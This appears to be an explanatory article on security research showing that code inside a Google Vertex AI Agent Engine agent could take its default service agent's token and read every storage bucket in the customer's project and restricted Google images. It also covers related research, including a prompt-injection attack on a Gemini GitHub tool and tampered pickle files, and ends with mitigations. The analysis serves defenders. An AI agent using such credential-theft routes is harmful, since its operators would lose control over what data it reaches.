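# The "Double Agents" research on over-privileged service agents in Google Vertex AI Agent Engine

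## Whose permissions a deployed agent uses

On 31 March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, which describes an attack on Google's cloud service for running AI agents. Code inside a deployed agent could take the credentials of the Google-managed account the agent ran under. With those credentials the researchers could read every storage bucket in the customer's cloud project and download restricted software images belonging to Google.

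Most of this follows from two defaults: which account an agent runs under, and what that account may read.

### Agents and their tools

Vertex AI Agent Engine runs customers' agents on Google's machines, so customers do not have to manage servers. An agent here is a program built around a language model. The model receives a request, chooses which of the functions supplied by the developer (its tools) to call, and writes an answer from what they return. The developer writes and uploads the agent, and people or other programs query it through an API.

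Google also offers the Agent Development Kit (ADK), which Google Cloud describes as an open-source toolkit for building, evaluating and deploying agents. Unit 42 built its test agent with ADK, though its report calls it the "Application Development Kit". Google Cloud also supports other frameworks, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, and accepts agents written in any programming language if they are packaged in a container, which holds a program and everything it needs to run.

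Agent Engine was formerly called Reasoning Engine, and the account and role discussed here still use the older name. On 22 April 2026, three weeks after Unit 42 published its research, Google made Vertex AI part of a new product family. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give Agent Engine's new name as Agent Runtime. The service is the same, but its name differs in documentation from different months of 2026.

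A tool is ordinary program code. In one of Google's introductory examples, the developer writes a function that contacts an exchange-rate service, so the model can answer a question about today's rate for euros to dollars. The model outputs the function's name and arguments, the agent program calls the function, and the result goes back to the model. The function runs in a container on Google's machines, with the container's network access and credentials. A function described to the model as a currency converter can also read files or call other Google services without any sign of this in its result.

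### One request, from question to file

Suppose a company deploys an agent that answers questions about sales, and an employee asks which region sold the most last quarter. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The model selects the tool that reads sales reports, and the agent program calls it.
2. The function has to open a file in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, which keeps files ("objects") in buckets. Cloud Storage will not return a private file to an anonymous caller, so the function needs an access token, a short-lived credential that lets its holder act as a particular identity.
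3. The function gets the token from the metadata service, an internal address from which software running on Google Cloud obtains its identity's tokens.
4. The function sends the token along with its request for the file. Cloud Storage works out which identity the token represents, checks what that identity may do, and returns the file.
5. The model turns the figures into an answer for the employee.

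An advantage of this arrangement is that the developer never has to put a password or secret key into the code. Google Cloud's *Service accounts*, a guide to identities on its virtual machines, describes the same advantage for applications there. But any code in the agent's runtime can request the token from the metadata service, whatever the code's purpose. A 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* included a small agent whose only function queried that service for the number of the project it was running in. Unit 42's agent queried the same service and obtained credentials.

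The example involves the developer who deployed the agent, the employee who queried it, and the identity the agent runs under. Cloud Storage checks only the agent's identity, so the employee will get the figures even without permission to open the sales file, unless the developer has written a check into the agent.

The agent's access to data also doesn't depend on the developer's own access. Someone who can deploy agents but cannot read a given bucket can deploy an agent that reads it, as Google now states in its description of the agent's default role. How much access the developer gains this way depends on the deployment method. One method stages the agent in a storage bucket first, and in its setup guide Google tells developers using that method to ask for the Storage Admin role on the project, which would let them read the buckets anyway. Deploying from source files needs no bucket,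 so a developer using that method may have no storage access of their own, and in that case the agent gives them much more access than they had.

Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* describes an option in which the agent asks each end user for consent and then acts with that user's authorization. An agent that uses only its service account can reach everything the account can reach, regardless of who is asking.

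### Service accounts and service agents

A service account is a Google Cloud identity for software instead of a person. Customers create and manage some service accounts, and can choose their permissions, disable them, or delete them. Google creates and manages the rest, which it calls service agents, so that its own services can act in a customer's project. For instance, Cloud Logging needs a service agent to write a customer's logs into the customer's storage buckets. Unit 42 calls the service agent that Agent Engine uses a Per-Project, Per-Product Service Agent, or P4SA.

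Service agents are easy to overlook. Google creates them outside the customer's project, so they do not appear in the project's list of service accounts, and the console page that shows permissions hides them until an administrator ticks a box. According to Google's documentation, it can also be hard to tell from audit logs on whose behalf a service agent acted, although some service agents add that information to their log entries.

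On Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service, a customer cannot attach a service agent to a machine. The customer's programs must run under an account that the customer controls, while service agents do Google's own work in the background. On Agent Engine, the customer's agent runs under the service agent by default. Code that the customer wrote or copied from elsewhere therefore holds a kind of identity that it could never hold on a Compute Engine machine. This seems to be the least obvious part of the design, and a developer who knows Compute Engine well would have little reason to expect it.

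### Three kinds of project

A project is Google Cloud's basic unit for grouping resources and the permissions on them. Agent Engine involves three kinds:

- The consumer project belongs to the customer. It contains the customer's buckets and other data, and it is where the customer turns the service on.
- The producer project belongs to Google and hosts the underlying service, here Vertex AI.
- The tenant project also belongs to Google, but it hosts resources for one customer only. The deployed agent runs here.

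Google Cloud says tenant projects give each customer a separate environment to keep their data isolated from other customers' data. Unit 42 describes the tenant project more narrowly, as dedicated to the particular deployed instance.

The agent's code and the customer's data sit in different projects with different owners, and the service agent connects them. The agent obtains the service agent's token while running in Google's tenant project, and the token carries permissions in the customer's consumer project. The sales agent needs a link like this to read a sales report, but the link also lets code in the tenant project access whatever customer data the service agent's permissions allow.

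### The access rule

Google limits what software can do with a token in two separate ways. The first is Identity and Access Management (IAM), in which an administrator, or Google itself, grants an identity one or more roles. An IAM role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to list buckets or to download objects. The second is the OAuth scope, a limit inside the token on which Google services it works with. The rule that combines them is:

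> A call succeeds only if the identity has the IAM permission for that action **and** the token has a scope that covers it.

Google's guide to virtual machines gives examples of how either an account's roles or a machine's scope can limit access. If a machine has the broadest Google Cloud scope but its account holds only three narrow roles, programs on it can do only what those roles permit. If the account holds a role with full control over storage objects but the machine's scope is read-only for storage, requests from Google's standard tools and libraries can read objects but not change them.

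Scopes are a weaker limit than IAM roles. Google calls scopes on virtual machines a legacy method, and they do not apply there to calls that use gRPC, a common protocol for communication between programs. Google advises setting the broad scope and limiting access through IAM roles. Unit 42 found that the default scopes on Agent Engine were wide and that customers could not edit them, so an agent's access depended almost entirely on the permissions in its IAM role.

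### What the default role contains

The role is `roles/aiplatform.reasoningEngineServiceAgent`. As of July 2026 Google Cloud's role reference listed 56 permissions in it, which fall into these groups:

| Area | What the role permits |
|---|---|
| Cloud Storage | Listing buckets and reading their settings; listing and downloading objects |
| Sessions and memories | Creating, reading, changing and deleting them |
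| Model endpoints | Creating, deploying, querying and deleting them |
| Linked code repositories | Looking up the links and fetching tokens for reading the code |
| Tool registry | Looking up tools and tool servers available to agents |
| Content filtering | Running prompts and responses through Google's filter, Model Armor |
| Logs, metrics and traces | Writing them |
| The project itself | Looking up its details and using its enabled services |

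Many of these are what one would expect a working agent to need. It has to call a model, for example, and write logs.

The storage group has the same four permissions that Unit 42 reported: `storage.buckets.list`, `storage.buckets.get`, `storage.objects.list` and `storage.objects.get`. Permission to download objects is of limited use without knowing their names, but the two list permissions provide the names of every bucket and every object in it, so someone with all four permissions can copy everything.

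The role has no permission to write, alter or delete stored objects. Some related roles in the same reference have broader permissions. For example, the service agent for Vertex AI extensions that run custom code can delete objects and change who has access to them.

Sessions and memories deserve as much attention as the buckets because the default role can rewrite and delete them, not just read them. A session is the record of a conversation with an agent, and memories are information that Google's Memory Bank feature keeps from such conversations for later use. Nothing in the role's list of permissions restricts an agent to its own sessions and memories. According to Google's setup guide, the roles that come with its newer agent identity option do impose that restriction, which suggests that the default role lets an agent access other agents' conversations.

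The permission to fetch read tokens for linked code repositories could also expose source code that customers have connected to the project. Unit 42 did not report testing this.

### One project, one account

The resources a role covers depend on where it is granted. Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree, with the organization at the top, followed by folders, projects, and individual resources such as buckets. Google Cloud's *2.1 IAM*, a set of training slides, explains that resources inherit the roles granted at the levels above them. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google automatically grants a service agent its role on the project when it creates the account.

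A project-wide grant of `storage.objects.get` therefore covers every bucket in the project, including those created after the agent went live. The sales agent needs only one bucket of reports, but if the project also holds payroll exports and database backups, the agent's identity can read those too, even if no one has made a mistake. Google presumably chose a broad grant because it cannot know in advance which files an agent will need, and a narrow one would cause many new agents to fail on their first request. The grant applies only within the project, so the service agent cannot access the company's other projects unless someone gives it a role there.

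Least privilege is a standard security rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. The sales agent should therefore be able to read one bucket and the currency converter none, but the default role lets both read every bucket.

All agents in a project that run on the default use the same service agent and therefore have the same permissions, which tend to grow. When an agent needs something outside the default role, Google's setup guide says the administrator can grant the service agent additional roles. Suppose the company adds a third agent that looks up customer records in a database, and the administrator grants the service agent access to those records. The currency converter can now read them too. The company can avoid this by giving an agent a custom service account or its own agent identity. An August 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends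 agent identity, but an agent still runs under the shared service agent if its developer makes no choice.

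## What Unit 42 did and what the credentials reached

Unit 42 tested these defaults on its own agent, which it built with ADK and deployed in a controlled environment. The researchers gave the agent a tool that requested the runtime's details, including its credentials, from the metadata service and returned the response. When they sent the agent a query, the reply contained the service agent's access token, the name of the Google project hosting the agent, the identity the agent ran under and its OAuth scopes.

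The metadata service responds to requests from any code in the runtime, so the researchers had not needed to break in to get the token. The attack itself began when they took the token from the reply and used it to authenticate to Google's services as the service agent. The agent's malicious code could therefore be very small, as it only had to fetch some text and return it. Access tokens expire, but the tool requested credentials again on every query, so anyone able to keep querying the agent could presumably get a new token when the old one expired.

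Calls to the researchers' agent exposed the service agent's credentials because of the tool they had put in it. An ordinary agent uses its token without showing it to the user. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, overstated this when it wrote that any call to a deployed agent exposes the credentials.

Google has since changed how ADK deploys agents, and Unit 42 warns that its published code sample may no longer work. Unit 42 does not say that the change stops an agent from requesting its own token.

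### Where the token worked

The researchers used the token in several places. They also raised some possibilities that they did not test, which are the last three rows here:

| Target | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage buckets in the consumer project | Read the data | Worked for every bucket |
| Google's private software registry | Download images named in the deployment logs | Worked |
| The same registry | List what else it held | Worked, and showed images the researchers had not known of |
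| Storage buckets in the tenant project | List them and read deployment files | Worked |
| A restricted Google bucket named in those files | Open it | Access denied |
| Gmail, Drive and Calendar | No attempt reported | Scopes present, permissions absent by default |
| Google's production images | No attempt to alter them reported | Google said its controls prevent this |
| The agent's pickle file | No attempt to run code through it | Untested |

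The first row matters most for customers. Unit 42's heading for this result, "From Agent to Storage Admin", overstates it. Storage Admin is a Google role with full control over buckets and their objects, whereas the service agent had only the four read permissions. An attacker with this token could copy a company's payroll exports and database backups but could not delete them, replace them or encrypt them for ransom. The default role also allows changes to agents' sessions and memories, but Unit 42 did not report trying any.

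### Google's private images

While the researchers' agent was deploying, the name of a private Google repository appeared in the logs. The repository was in Artifact Registry, Google's service for storing container images, which are the packaged files from which containers start. Unit 42 used the service agent's token to download images from that repository and others, including images that it says form the core of the Reasoning Engine.

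The researchers also checked whether the repositories were open to everyone. They tried a service account from the consumer project and an ordinary user account, and neither got in. For one of the two repositories, the ordinary user saw only a general loading error, which is weak evidence alone, but for the other, the console showed a message that additional access was needed. Together with the service account's failed attempt, this is good evidence that Google had given access to the service agent and not to customers.

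The researchers could also use the token to list the registry's other contents. They say they found numerous restricted images this way, but they don't give a number or say that they downloaded them all.

The damage from this is harder to judge. Unit 42 argues that the images expose Google's intellectual property and would help an attacker look for further vulnerabilities or outdated software. That is plausible, but Unit 42 does not report finding a vulnerability in the images. It also calls the production images "base images", which suggests that customers' agents run in containers built on top of them. If so, code inside an agent could probably already see some of the same files, and the token mainly added complete copies and a view of the other images.

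For this part of the attack, the researchers deployed an agent, took its token and used it to access Google's registry. This didn't require a victim among Google's customers, and any customer able to deploy an agent could presumably have done the same from their own project.

The researchers reported that they could list and download images in the registry of the Google project that hosts Vertex AI. They did not report control over the project's machines or access to anything else in it. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* described the result more broadly, as "unrestricted access" to the project.

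The worst possibility would have been write access to production images, which might have let an attacker get code into other customers' agents. Unit 42 raised this with Google's security team, which replied that controls nobody can override prevent the service agent from altering those images. Unit 42 regards the scenario as blocked by design. The evidence for this is Google's statement, since the researchers do not describe trying to overwrite an image themselves, which would have been reckless because other customers depend on that software.

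### The tenant project

In the tenant project, where the agent ran, the researchers found three deployment files: an archive with the Dockerfile (the instructions for building the agent's container), a list of the software packages the agent needed, and a pickle file of the agent's code.

The Dockerfile contained the names of internal Google projects and storage buckets, including a restricted bucket that the researchers tried and failed to open. The token did open the tenant project's buckets. The Hacker News does not clearly separate these two results, so a reader could think the token failed on the tenant project's buckets in general.

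Unit 42 calls the names sensitive and says they could be a starting point for further attacks. Knowing that a bucket exists gives an attacker a target, but here the permission check blocked access. The researchers also did not report reading another customer's data. They describe a tenant project as belonging to one deployed instance, so these files concerned their own agent.

### Gmail, Drive and Calendar

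The token's default OAuth scopes extended beyond Google Cloud to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, which are part of Google's office suite, Workspace. But Unit 42 found that the service agent lacks the matching IAM permissions for Workspace by default, so the scopes alone gave no access. Unit 42 describes this as an effective security boundary.

So the experiment does not show that a compromised agent can read a company's email. The researchers are concerned that if an administrator later gave the service agent access to some Workspace data, the scopes would already allow the token to be used there, and the customer could not narrow them. Security Point Break's *Google Vertex AI Flaw Turn Agents into ‘Double Agents’* (2026) wrongly calls the scopes "a set of master keys". The permissions in the IAM role gave access to the storage buckets, and the scopes were merely too broad to block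 it.

### The pickle file

Pickle is a Python format for saving a program's objects to a file so that another program can load them later. Loading a pickle file can run code chosen by whoever made the file, and Python's documentation warns against loading one from an untrusted source. Unit 42 says that an attacker who altered an agent's pickle file could run code inside the agent and leave a lasting backdoor, but that testing this was outside the scope of its work. The researchers loaded the file in a contained environment to inspect it, and they report seeing some of Google's proprietary source code there, though they do not show any.

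It is unclear whether the stolen token would have helped with such an attack. It could only read objects in the consumer project, and the researchers do not report having write access to the tenant project's buckets. An attacker would need to get write access another way, or swap the file before Google's service loaded it.

Unit 42's later *Pickle in the Middle* demonstrated a swap of this kind in another part of Vertex AI, where customers upload machine learning models rather than agents. Google's upload software chose a predictable name for the storage bucket and did not check who owned it. An attacker could create a bucket with that name first, wait for the victim's model to arrive, and replace it with a malicious one in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service agent read it. In the researchers' test, an automatic function replaced the model about 1.4 seconds after the upload, and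 the service agent read the malicious file about a second later. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and took the credentials of a service account in the tenant project.

Google finished fixing that problem on 15 April 2026. The result does not directly apply to Agent Engine, because it depended on a specific mistake in how the software handled model uploads. But it makes the general concern about pickle files more credible, since the researchers used a swapped file to steal credentials on the same platform.

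Only some deployment methods create a pickle file. According to Google Cloud's deployment guide, uploading an agent object directly from a Python session still creates one and stages it in Cloud Storage. The guide lists no pickle file for agents deployed from source files, a Git repository, a Dockerfile or a finished container image. *Deploying Agents with Inline Source on Vertex AI Agent Engine*, a post on Google's developer forum, calls pickle files unsuitable for production, partly because they complicate security reviews. Pickle files are much harder to inspect than source code.

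### How an attacker's code could get into an agent

Everything the researchers did depends on the attacker's code running inside the agent. This was easy in the experiment because Unit 42 wrote and deployed the agent itself. A real attacker would first have to get code running inside an agent, and how difficult that is depends a lot on the route.

One route is a malicious agent that someone shares publicly. It could do a useful job and also contain a function like the researchers' tool, and a company that deployed it without reading the code would supply the permissions. Unit 42 says that malicious actors already disguise malware as helpful productivity agents, but gives no example. In the experiment, the researchers read the token in their own agent's reply. Someone who shared an agent usually could not query it once another company had deployed it, so the code would have to send the token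 out over the network or copy the company's files itself. Neither sounds difficult for code with network access, but the researchers did not test either.

This can happen even if the company doesn't adopt a whole agent from a stranger. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consulting business, warns that a single poisoned dependency or extension can let an attacker use a trusted agent to explore and move through its owner's systems. In earlier research on Vertex AI, Unit 42 described a similar risk in which a team deploys a poisoned model from a public repository and that model steals the team's other models.

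An attacker could also tamper with an agent that a company already runs. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber showed that someone with permission to update an existing agent could insert code and take the same service agent's token. An attacker who had taken over a developer's account, or the source code from which a company deploys its agents, would be in a similar position.

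The experiment most closely matches the case of an insider who has permission to deploy agents. A developer with no storage access gains the most, but even one who could already read every bucket gains access to Google's private images, which the researchers' ordinary accounts could not reach. Such a developer might also benefit because requests made with the token come from the service agent, not from their own account.

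Unit 42 obtained the token through a tool that its researchers had written into the agent for that purpose. They did not demonstrate theft by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. An attacker who can only send text to someone else's agent is limited to the tools that agent has, and a currency converter that accepts two currency codes would be of little use. An agent with a tool that runs arbitrary code or opens any address it receives would be a much better target, and some such agents would probably leak their tokens.

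Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a prompt injection attack on a different Google tool, which runs the Gemini model automatically on software projects hosted on GitHub. Malicious text in a public GitHub issue led to full Editor access to a Google Cloud project, a role that can change most things in the project. The attack also needed a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools. An attack on Agent Engine would need a comparable weakness in the particular agent.

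### "Low-privilege users" and real-world use

The person querying Unit 42's agent got the token only because the agent's developer had arranged it. Deploying an agent also requires permissions, including those in the Vertex AI User role that Google Cloud's setup guide tells developers to ask for. Security Point Break reported that the flaw let "low-privilege users" turn agents against their owners, and that a malicious user could steal the data simply by prompting an agent. Unit 42's report does not discuss low-privilege users and supports neither claim.

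The phrase probably comes from Shparaga and Hasson, who wrote about "low-privileged users" two and a half months earlier under almost the same title. It fits their work better because they looked for the smallest set of permissions that would let someone update an agent. Even there, the user needed permission to change the agent, not just to ask it questions.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the attack on a real victim. Unit 42 reports only its own tests. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that nobody has confirmed active exploitation and that the problem has no CVE, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

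The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies the case as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that it directly led to harm, but this looks like a misreading of Unit 42's research. The entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*, names no victim and no attack outside the research, and its summary and reasons for the classification are labeled "AI generated".

The lack of reported victims is only modest reassurance, because a thief using the token would appear in a company's logs as the service agent, which routinely reads the company's files.

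## Whether this was a flaw or intended behaviour

Google had responded to reports of this kind of attack before Unit 42 published. On 15 January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson reported that someone with permission to update an agent could take over its service agent, and that Google had told them its services were "working as intended". Four days later, ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, described the same research as a high-severity vulnerability.

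These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because software can work as designed and still give people access their employer never meant them to have. Whether that counts as a flaw depends partly on how "flaw" is defined.

### Vulnerability, excessive default or confused deputy

A software vulnerability, in the narrow sense, is a mistake that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. An excessive default is a standard setting that allows more than the task needs, so someone can use the extra access without breaking a rule.

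In a confused deputy attack, someone gets a program to use permissions that they lack themselves. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the billing records because the system checks only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

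It is hard to call Unit 42's access to the customer's buckets a vulnerability in the narrow sense, because the metadata service and Cloud Storage both worked as designed and no check failed.

It was clearly an excessive default, since an agent that needs one bucket can read all of them.

Whether it was also a confused deputy problem depends on which program one treats as the deputy. Unit 42's researchers wrote the agent themselves, so they did not trick it into anything. But the description fits Agent Engine well, because it ran a developer's code with the service agent's permissions, whether or not the developer had those permissions too. The description also fits the sales agent when an employee uses it to get figures they could not open themselves.

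### The argument that it was a flaw

Shparaga and Hasson call their attack a privilege escalation, because the attacker ends up with permissions that the attack did not require. Their argument can be laid out like this:

1. Deploying or updating an agent requires certain permissions.
2. The agent's account holds other permissions, such as reading every bucket in the project.
3. Anyone who controls the agent's code can use the account's permissions.
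4. So a person who may deploy or update agents gains access that nobody granted them.

Their experiment supports the first three steps. They hid code for remote access inside an ordinary currency conversion tool and updated an agent to include the tool. When a query triggered the tool, they got control of the machine running the agent, which was using the default service agent. The attacker doesn't have to send the query, since a legitimate user's question about exchange rates would also run the code.

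Shparaga and Hasson then looked for the smallest set of permissions that would work. They found that an attacker needed no storage permission in the victim's project. Deploying with ADK normally goes through a storage bucket, but a public bucket from any account would do. This matters because an attacker who already had some storage access would gain less from the attack. They list the permission to update agents, `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update`, as the starting point. With it, an attacker could read the project's stored files, the chat sessions and the agents' memories.

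Google could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. An administrator granted the permission to update agents, and if that permission includes access to whatever the agent can reach, the administrator granted that access too. The disagreement is about whether administrators could be expected to know this.

To attach an ordinary service account to a Google Cloud resource, a user generally needs a separate permission to act as that account, `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, so an administrator has to decide who may use the account's access. With Agent Engine's default account, permission to deploy or update an agent seems to give a user that access without a separate decision.

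### Viewer to root on Ray clusters

Google also answered "working as intended" to Shparaga and Hasson's other finding, but that answer is harder to defend here. The finding concerns Ray, a software library for running AI workloads across many machines, which customers can use on Vertex AI. Someone with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, could click a link in Google's console and get a command line with full control of a cluster's main machine. From there they could take the token of the Custom Code Service Agent, a more powerful account than Agent Engine's.

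That token let a "viewer" read and write storage buckets, logs and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The account's role also included permissions to obtain other accounts' tokens, but the token's OAuth scopes blocked those operations.

One can argue that someone who deploys code should expect to have the same access as that code, but this is much harder to argue for someone with a read-only role.

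### The case for Google

Google's position on Agent Engine is stronger than the phrase "working as intended" suggests, because Google had documented the general behavior before either group published. *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese version of the access control page from May 2025, explains that a Vertex AI resource acts under its own identity, not its creator's. It warns that such an identity may be able to read all the project's data in Cloud Storage and BigQuery, and adds that customers of some services can choose a different service account.

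There is also a good reason not to give an agent its developer's permissions. An agent may run for years and serve a whole department. If its access were limited to its developer's, it would stop working when the developer changed jobs, and developers would need personal access to all the data their agents handle. An agent needs its own identity, with enough access to work when someone first tries it.

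Permission to change a program that holds credentials is powerful on any computer system, and Google can't fully protect a company that gives it to people the company doesn't trust. Developers who already held the Storage Admin role, as Google's setup guide advised, gained no new access to stored files.

I put the most weight on the point about identity, but it only justifies giving the agent a separate account, not giving that account access to every bucket in the project.

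### What documentation can settle

Google warned in 2025 that the permissions of service agents "can include" broad read access, but did not say which services this applied to. The page did not list Agent Engine's account among the service agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, in its July 2026 version, lists five service agents in the same table and still omits that account. A careful administrator would have learned from the page that some Vertex AI accounts can have broad read access, but not that a newly deployed agent runs under one of them.

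Google later became more specific, stating in its July 2026 description of Agent Engine's default role that permission to create an agent "implies read access" to the storage objects in the customer's project. In doing so, Google concedes most of Shparaga and Hasson's argument, since it now tells administrators directly that anyone allowed to create agents can also read those objects.

Google's sentence is still incomplete. It mentions creating an agent, but Shparaga and Hasson only needed to update one. It covers stored files but not the conversations and memories that the same role also gives access to.

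More fundamentally, a warning of this kind helps with only one sort of attacker. It helps an administrator decide which employees should be able to deploy agents, but it doesn't protect against a malicious agent that a trusted developer deploys in good faith. Even if the administrator has read all the documentation, an attacker who had no permissions in the project still gets access to every bucket. Only narrower access for the agent would reduce that damage.

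Unit 42 makes a milder version of this point, writing that the security implications of documented behavior "may not be immediately obvious". It also calls broad default permissions a "security flaw by design". That seems about right for the customer's data, because Google intended the access but it was a poor default.

### What Google changed

Unit 42 says its research prompted Google to revise the documentation on how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents. The sentence about creating agents is probably part of that revision, although its exact date is uncertain.

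The best clue is a similar warning about the role used for customers' own training code. In July 2026 Google described the permission to create training jobs as "highly privileged" and wrote that it "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery. The 12 March 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* describes that role without any warning, so Google added the warning on training jobs between March and July. It may well have added the one on agents at the same time. Shparaga and Hasson's report could also have contributed, because Google had forwarded it to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

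The access itself changed little, if at all. In July 2026 the default role still had the four storage permissions that Unit 42 had criticized. Google also changed how ADK deploys agents, but Unit 42 does not explain what the change was or whether Google made it for security reasons. SecurityWeek wrote in its headline that Google "addresses" the security issues, which could lead customers to think they had nothing left to do.

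Unit 42 does not give the date it told Google about the problem, so it is unclear how long Google took to respond, or whether Google already knew about Unit 42's work when it answered Shparaga and Hasson.

The lack of a CVE fits Google's view that this was not a vulnerability, but it is weak evidence because Google would usually decide whether to assign a CVE for a service it runs.

### Google's own registry

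None of Google's arguments apply well to the restricted software images. The warning in the role description concerns the customer's project, and customers cannot control who can read Google's registry. Google had also blocked ordinary customer accounts from the repositories, so it evidently did not want customers browsing them.

Part of the access may have been intended. Agent Engine has to fetch an image to start an agent's container, and Google may have let the service agent do the fetching. That would explain why the token could download the image an agent needs, but not why it could also list many other restricted images. Unit 42 calls this a misconfiguration, and it is the closest thing in the report to a vulnerability in the narrow sense.

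A customer can protect its own files by choosing a different service account, but this would not protect Google's images. Someone who wanted those images could deploy an agent in their own project and keep the default account. Only Google can prevent this, and Unit 42 does not say whether it has.

Google had been told of a similar problem before Unit 42 found this one in Agent Engine. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes using another Vertex AI service agent to download restricted images from Google's internal repositories, though Unit 42 could not tell how far that access extended. Because that was a different account, Google may have fixed the problem there without checking Agent Engine's account.

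### Cases that Google fixed

*ModeLeak* is also the closest precedent for the rest of the case. One of the two problems it described involved custom jobs, which run customer-written code on Vertex AI to train or tune a model. The researchers packaged their own code as a custom job and found that it ran under the Custom Code Service Agent. With only the permission to create custom jobs, they could use that account's credentials to list, read and export data from the project's buckets and BigQuery datasets.

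This argument is nearly the same as the one about Agent Engine, but it concerns a training job instead of an agent. Yet Unit 42 wrote that Google had "implemented fixes" for both problems, and SC Media reported that Google had fixed two vulnerabilities. If Google treated the access as a vulnerability in 2024, its answer in January 2026 looks inconsistent.

Google's fixes are less clear than those reports suggest. Unit 42 does not describe them. In July 2026 the Custom Code Service Agent's role could still create and delete buckets, read and write stored files, and read BigQuery tables. Google's new warning about "editor-level access" describes much the same escalation that Unit 42 reported. In the meantime, Shparaga and Hasson also reached this service agent's account through Ray and found that its token still gave wide access to data. Google may have closed a particular route or removed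 access to its internal images, but it does not seem to have removed the broad permissions.

The swapped model files in Unit 42's later *Pickle in the Middle* are a useful contrast:

| Finding | What the attacker needed | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Custom jobs in *ModeLeak* | Permission to create a training job | Fixes that Unit 42 does not describe, and later a warning in the documentation |
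| Ray clusters | The Vertex AI Viewer role | "Working as intended", with the report forwarded to the product team |
| Updating an agent | Permission to update agents | The same answer |
| *Double Agents* | Code running inside an agent | Revised documentation, a changed deployment process and advice to use another account |
| *Pickle in the Middle* | A bucket with a name the attacker could predict | A fix, completed on 15 April 2026 |

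Google could fix the flaw described in *Pickle in the Middle* by adding the missing check on who owned a bucket, without taking access away from customers who were using the service properly. Removing project-wide read access from Agent Engine's default account would be more disruptive, because it could break existing agents that depend on it. That risk is a reason for Google to be careful with agents that are already running, but a weaker reason to give new agents the same access.

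## How to limit what a compromised agent can reach

Google left the default role's storage permissions in place, so customers have to limit an agent's access themselves. Google suggested to Unit 42 that customers use Bring Your Own Service Account (BYOSA), which means creating a service account for the agent and using it instead of the default service agent. Google's setup guide now recommends a newer option, agent identity, which gives each agent its own identity.

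### Ten buckets and two agents

In a hypothetical example, a company has a project with ten storage buckets and two agents. The sales agent needs only the bucket of sales reports, and the support agent needs only the bucket of product manuals. Then someone gets hostile code into the sales agent.

| Identity the company chose | Buckets the sales agent can read | Does a stolen token work elsewhere? | Can the attacker read the support agent's bucket? |
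|---|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| One custom service account for both agents | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A custom service account for each agent | 1 | Yes | No |
| An agent identity for each agent | 1 | No, unless the developer turned the protection off | No |

The lower numbers apply only if the administrator grants read access on individual buckets. If the administrator grants it on the whole project, the sales agent can read all ten buckets whichever identity it has.

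Even the shared custom account reduces the exposure from ten buckets to two. But it needs access to every bucket that any of its agents uses, so the exposure grows as the company adds agents that use other buckets. With ten agents that each use a different bucket, the shared account would expose as many files as the default.

### Setting up a custom service account

In Google Cloud's setup guide, the administrator creates the service account, grants it the roles that the agent's code needs, and gives the developer the Service Account User role on it. The developer then specifies the account when deploying the agent. Because developers need this extra role, someone has to decide which of them may use the account.

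The guide also says that the account will likely need the Agent Platform User role. That role lets its holder deploy agents, which could undo much of the benefit. Hostile code in the sales agent could presumably use the role to deploy another agent under the default service agent and then read all ten buckets, though Unit 42 did not test this. A company could avoid the risk by writing a narrower role that allows model calls but no changes to agents.

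### How agent identity works

Agent identity is based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. Google Cloud describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The developer selects agent identity when creating the agent. Google Cloud derives the identity from the ID of that agent's resource, so no other agent has the same one.
2. Google Cloud issues a certificate to the agent's runtime. Together with a private key, the certificate lets the agent prove its identity. It is valid for 24 hours, and Google Cloud renews it automatically.
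3. When the agent needs to call a Google service, it requests an access token, and Google Cloud binds the token cryptographically to the certificate.
4. The agent connects to the service through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. Context-Aware Access, Google's system for checking the circumstances of a request, verifies that the token and the certificate belong together.
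5. IAM checks whether the agent has permission for the action, as it would for any other identity.

According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, using the token outside the agent's runtime fails with a 401 authentication error.

A company can also send its agents' traffic through Agent Gateway, which enforces rules on what agents may contact. The mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, so a different check has to cover the rest of the route. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a check that uses two cryptographic proofs, both of which must come from the same private key.

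A new agent identity starts with little access. Its two default roles let the agent write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. The agent cannot read any of the ten buckets until an administrator grants it access to one. The administrator can create the identity and set its permissions before anyone uploads the agent's code.

Ordinary service account tokens have no such binding by default. *What's new in IAM*, an April 2026 Google Cloud announcement by Hemrajani, mentions that Google has extended Context-Aware Access to service accounts, but gives no details. Customers may therefore be able to restrict where a custom account's token works, but they would have to configure this themselves.

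### What token binding does not stop

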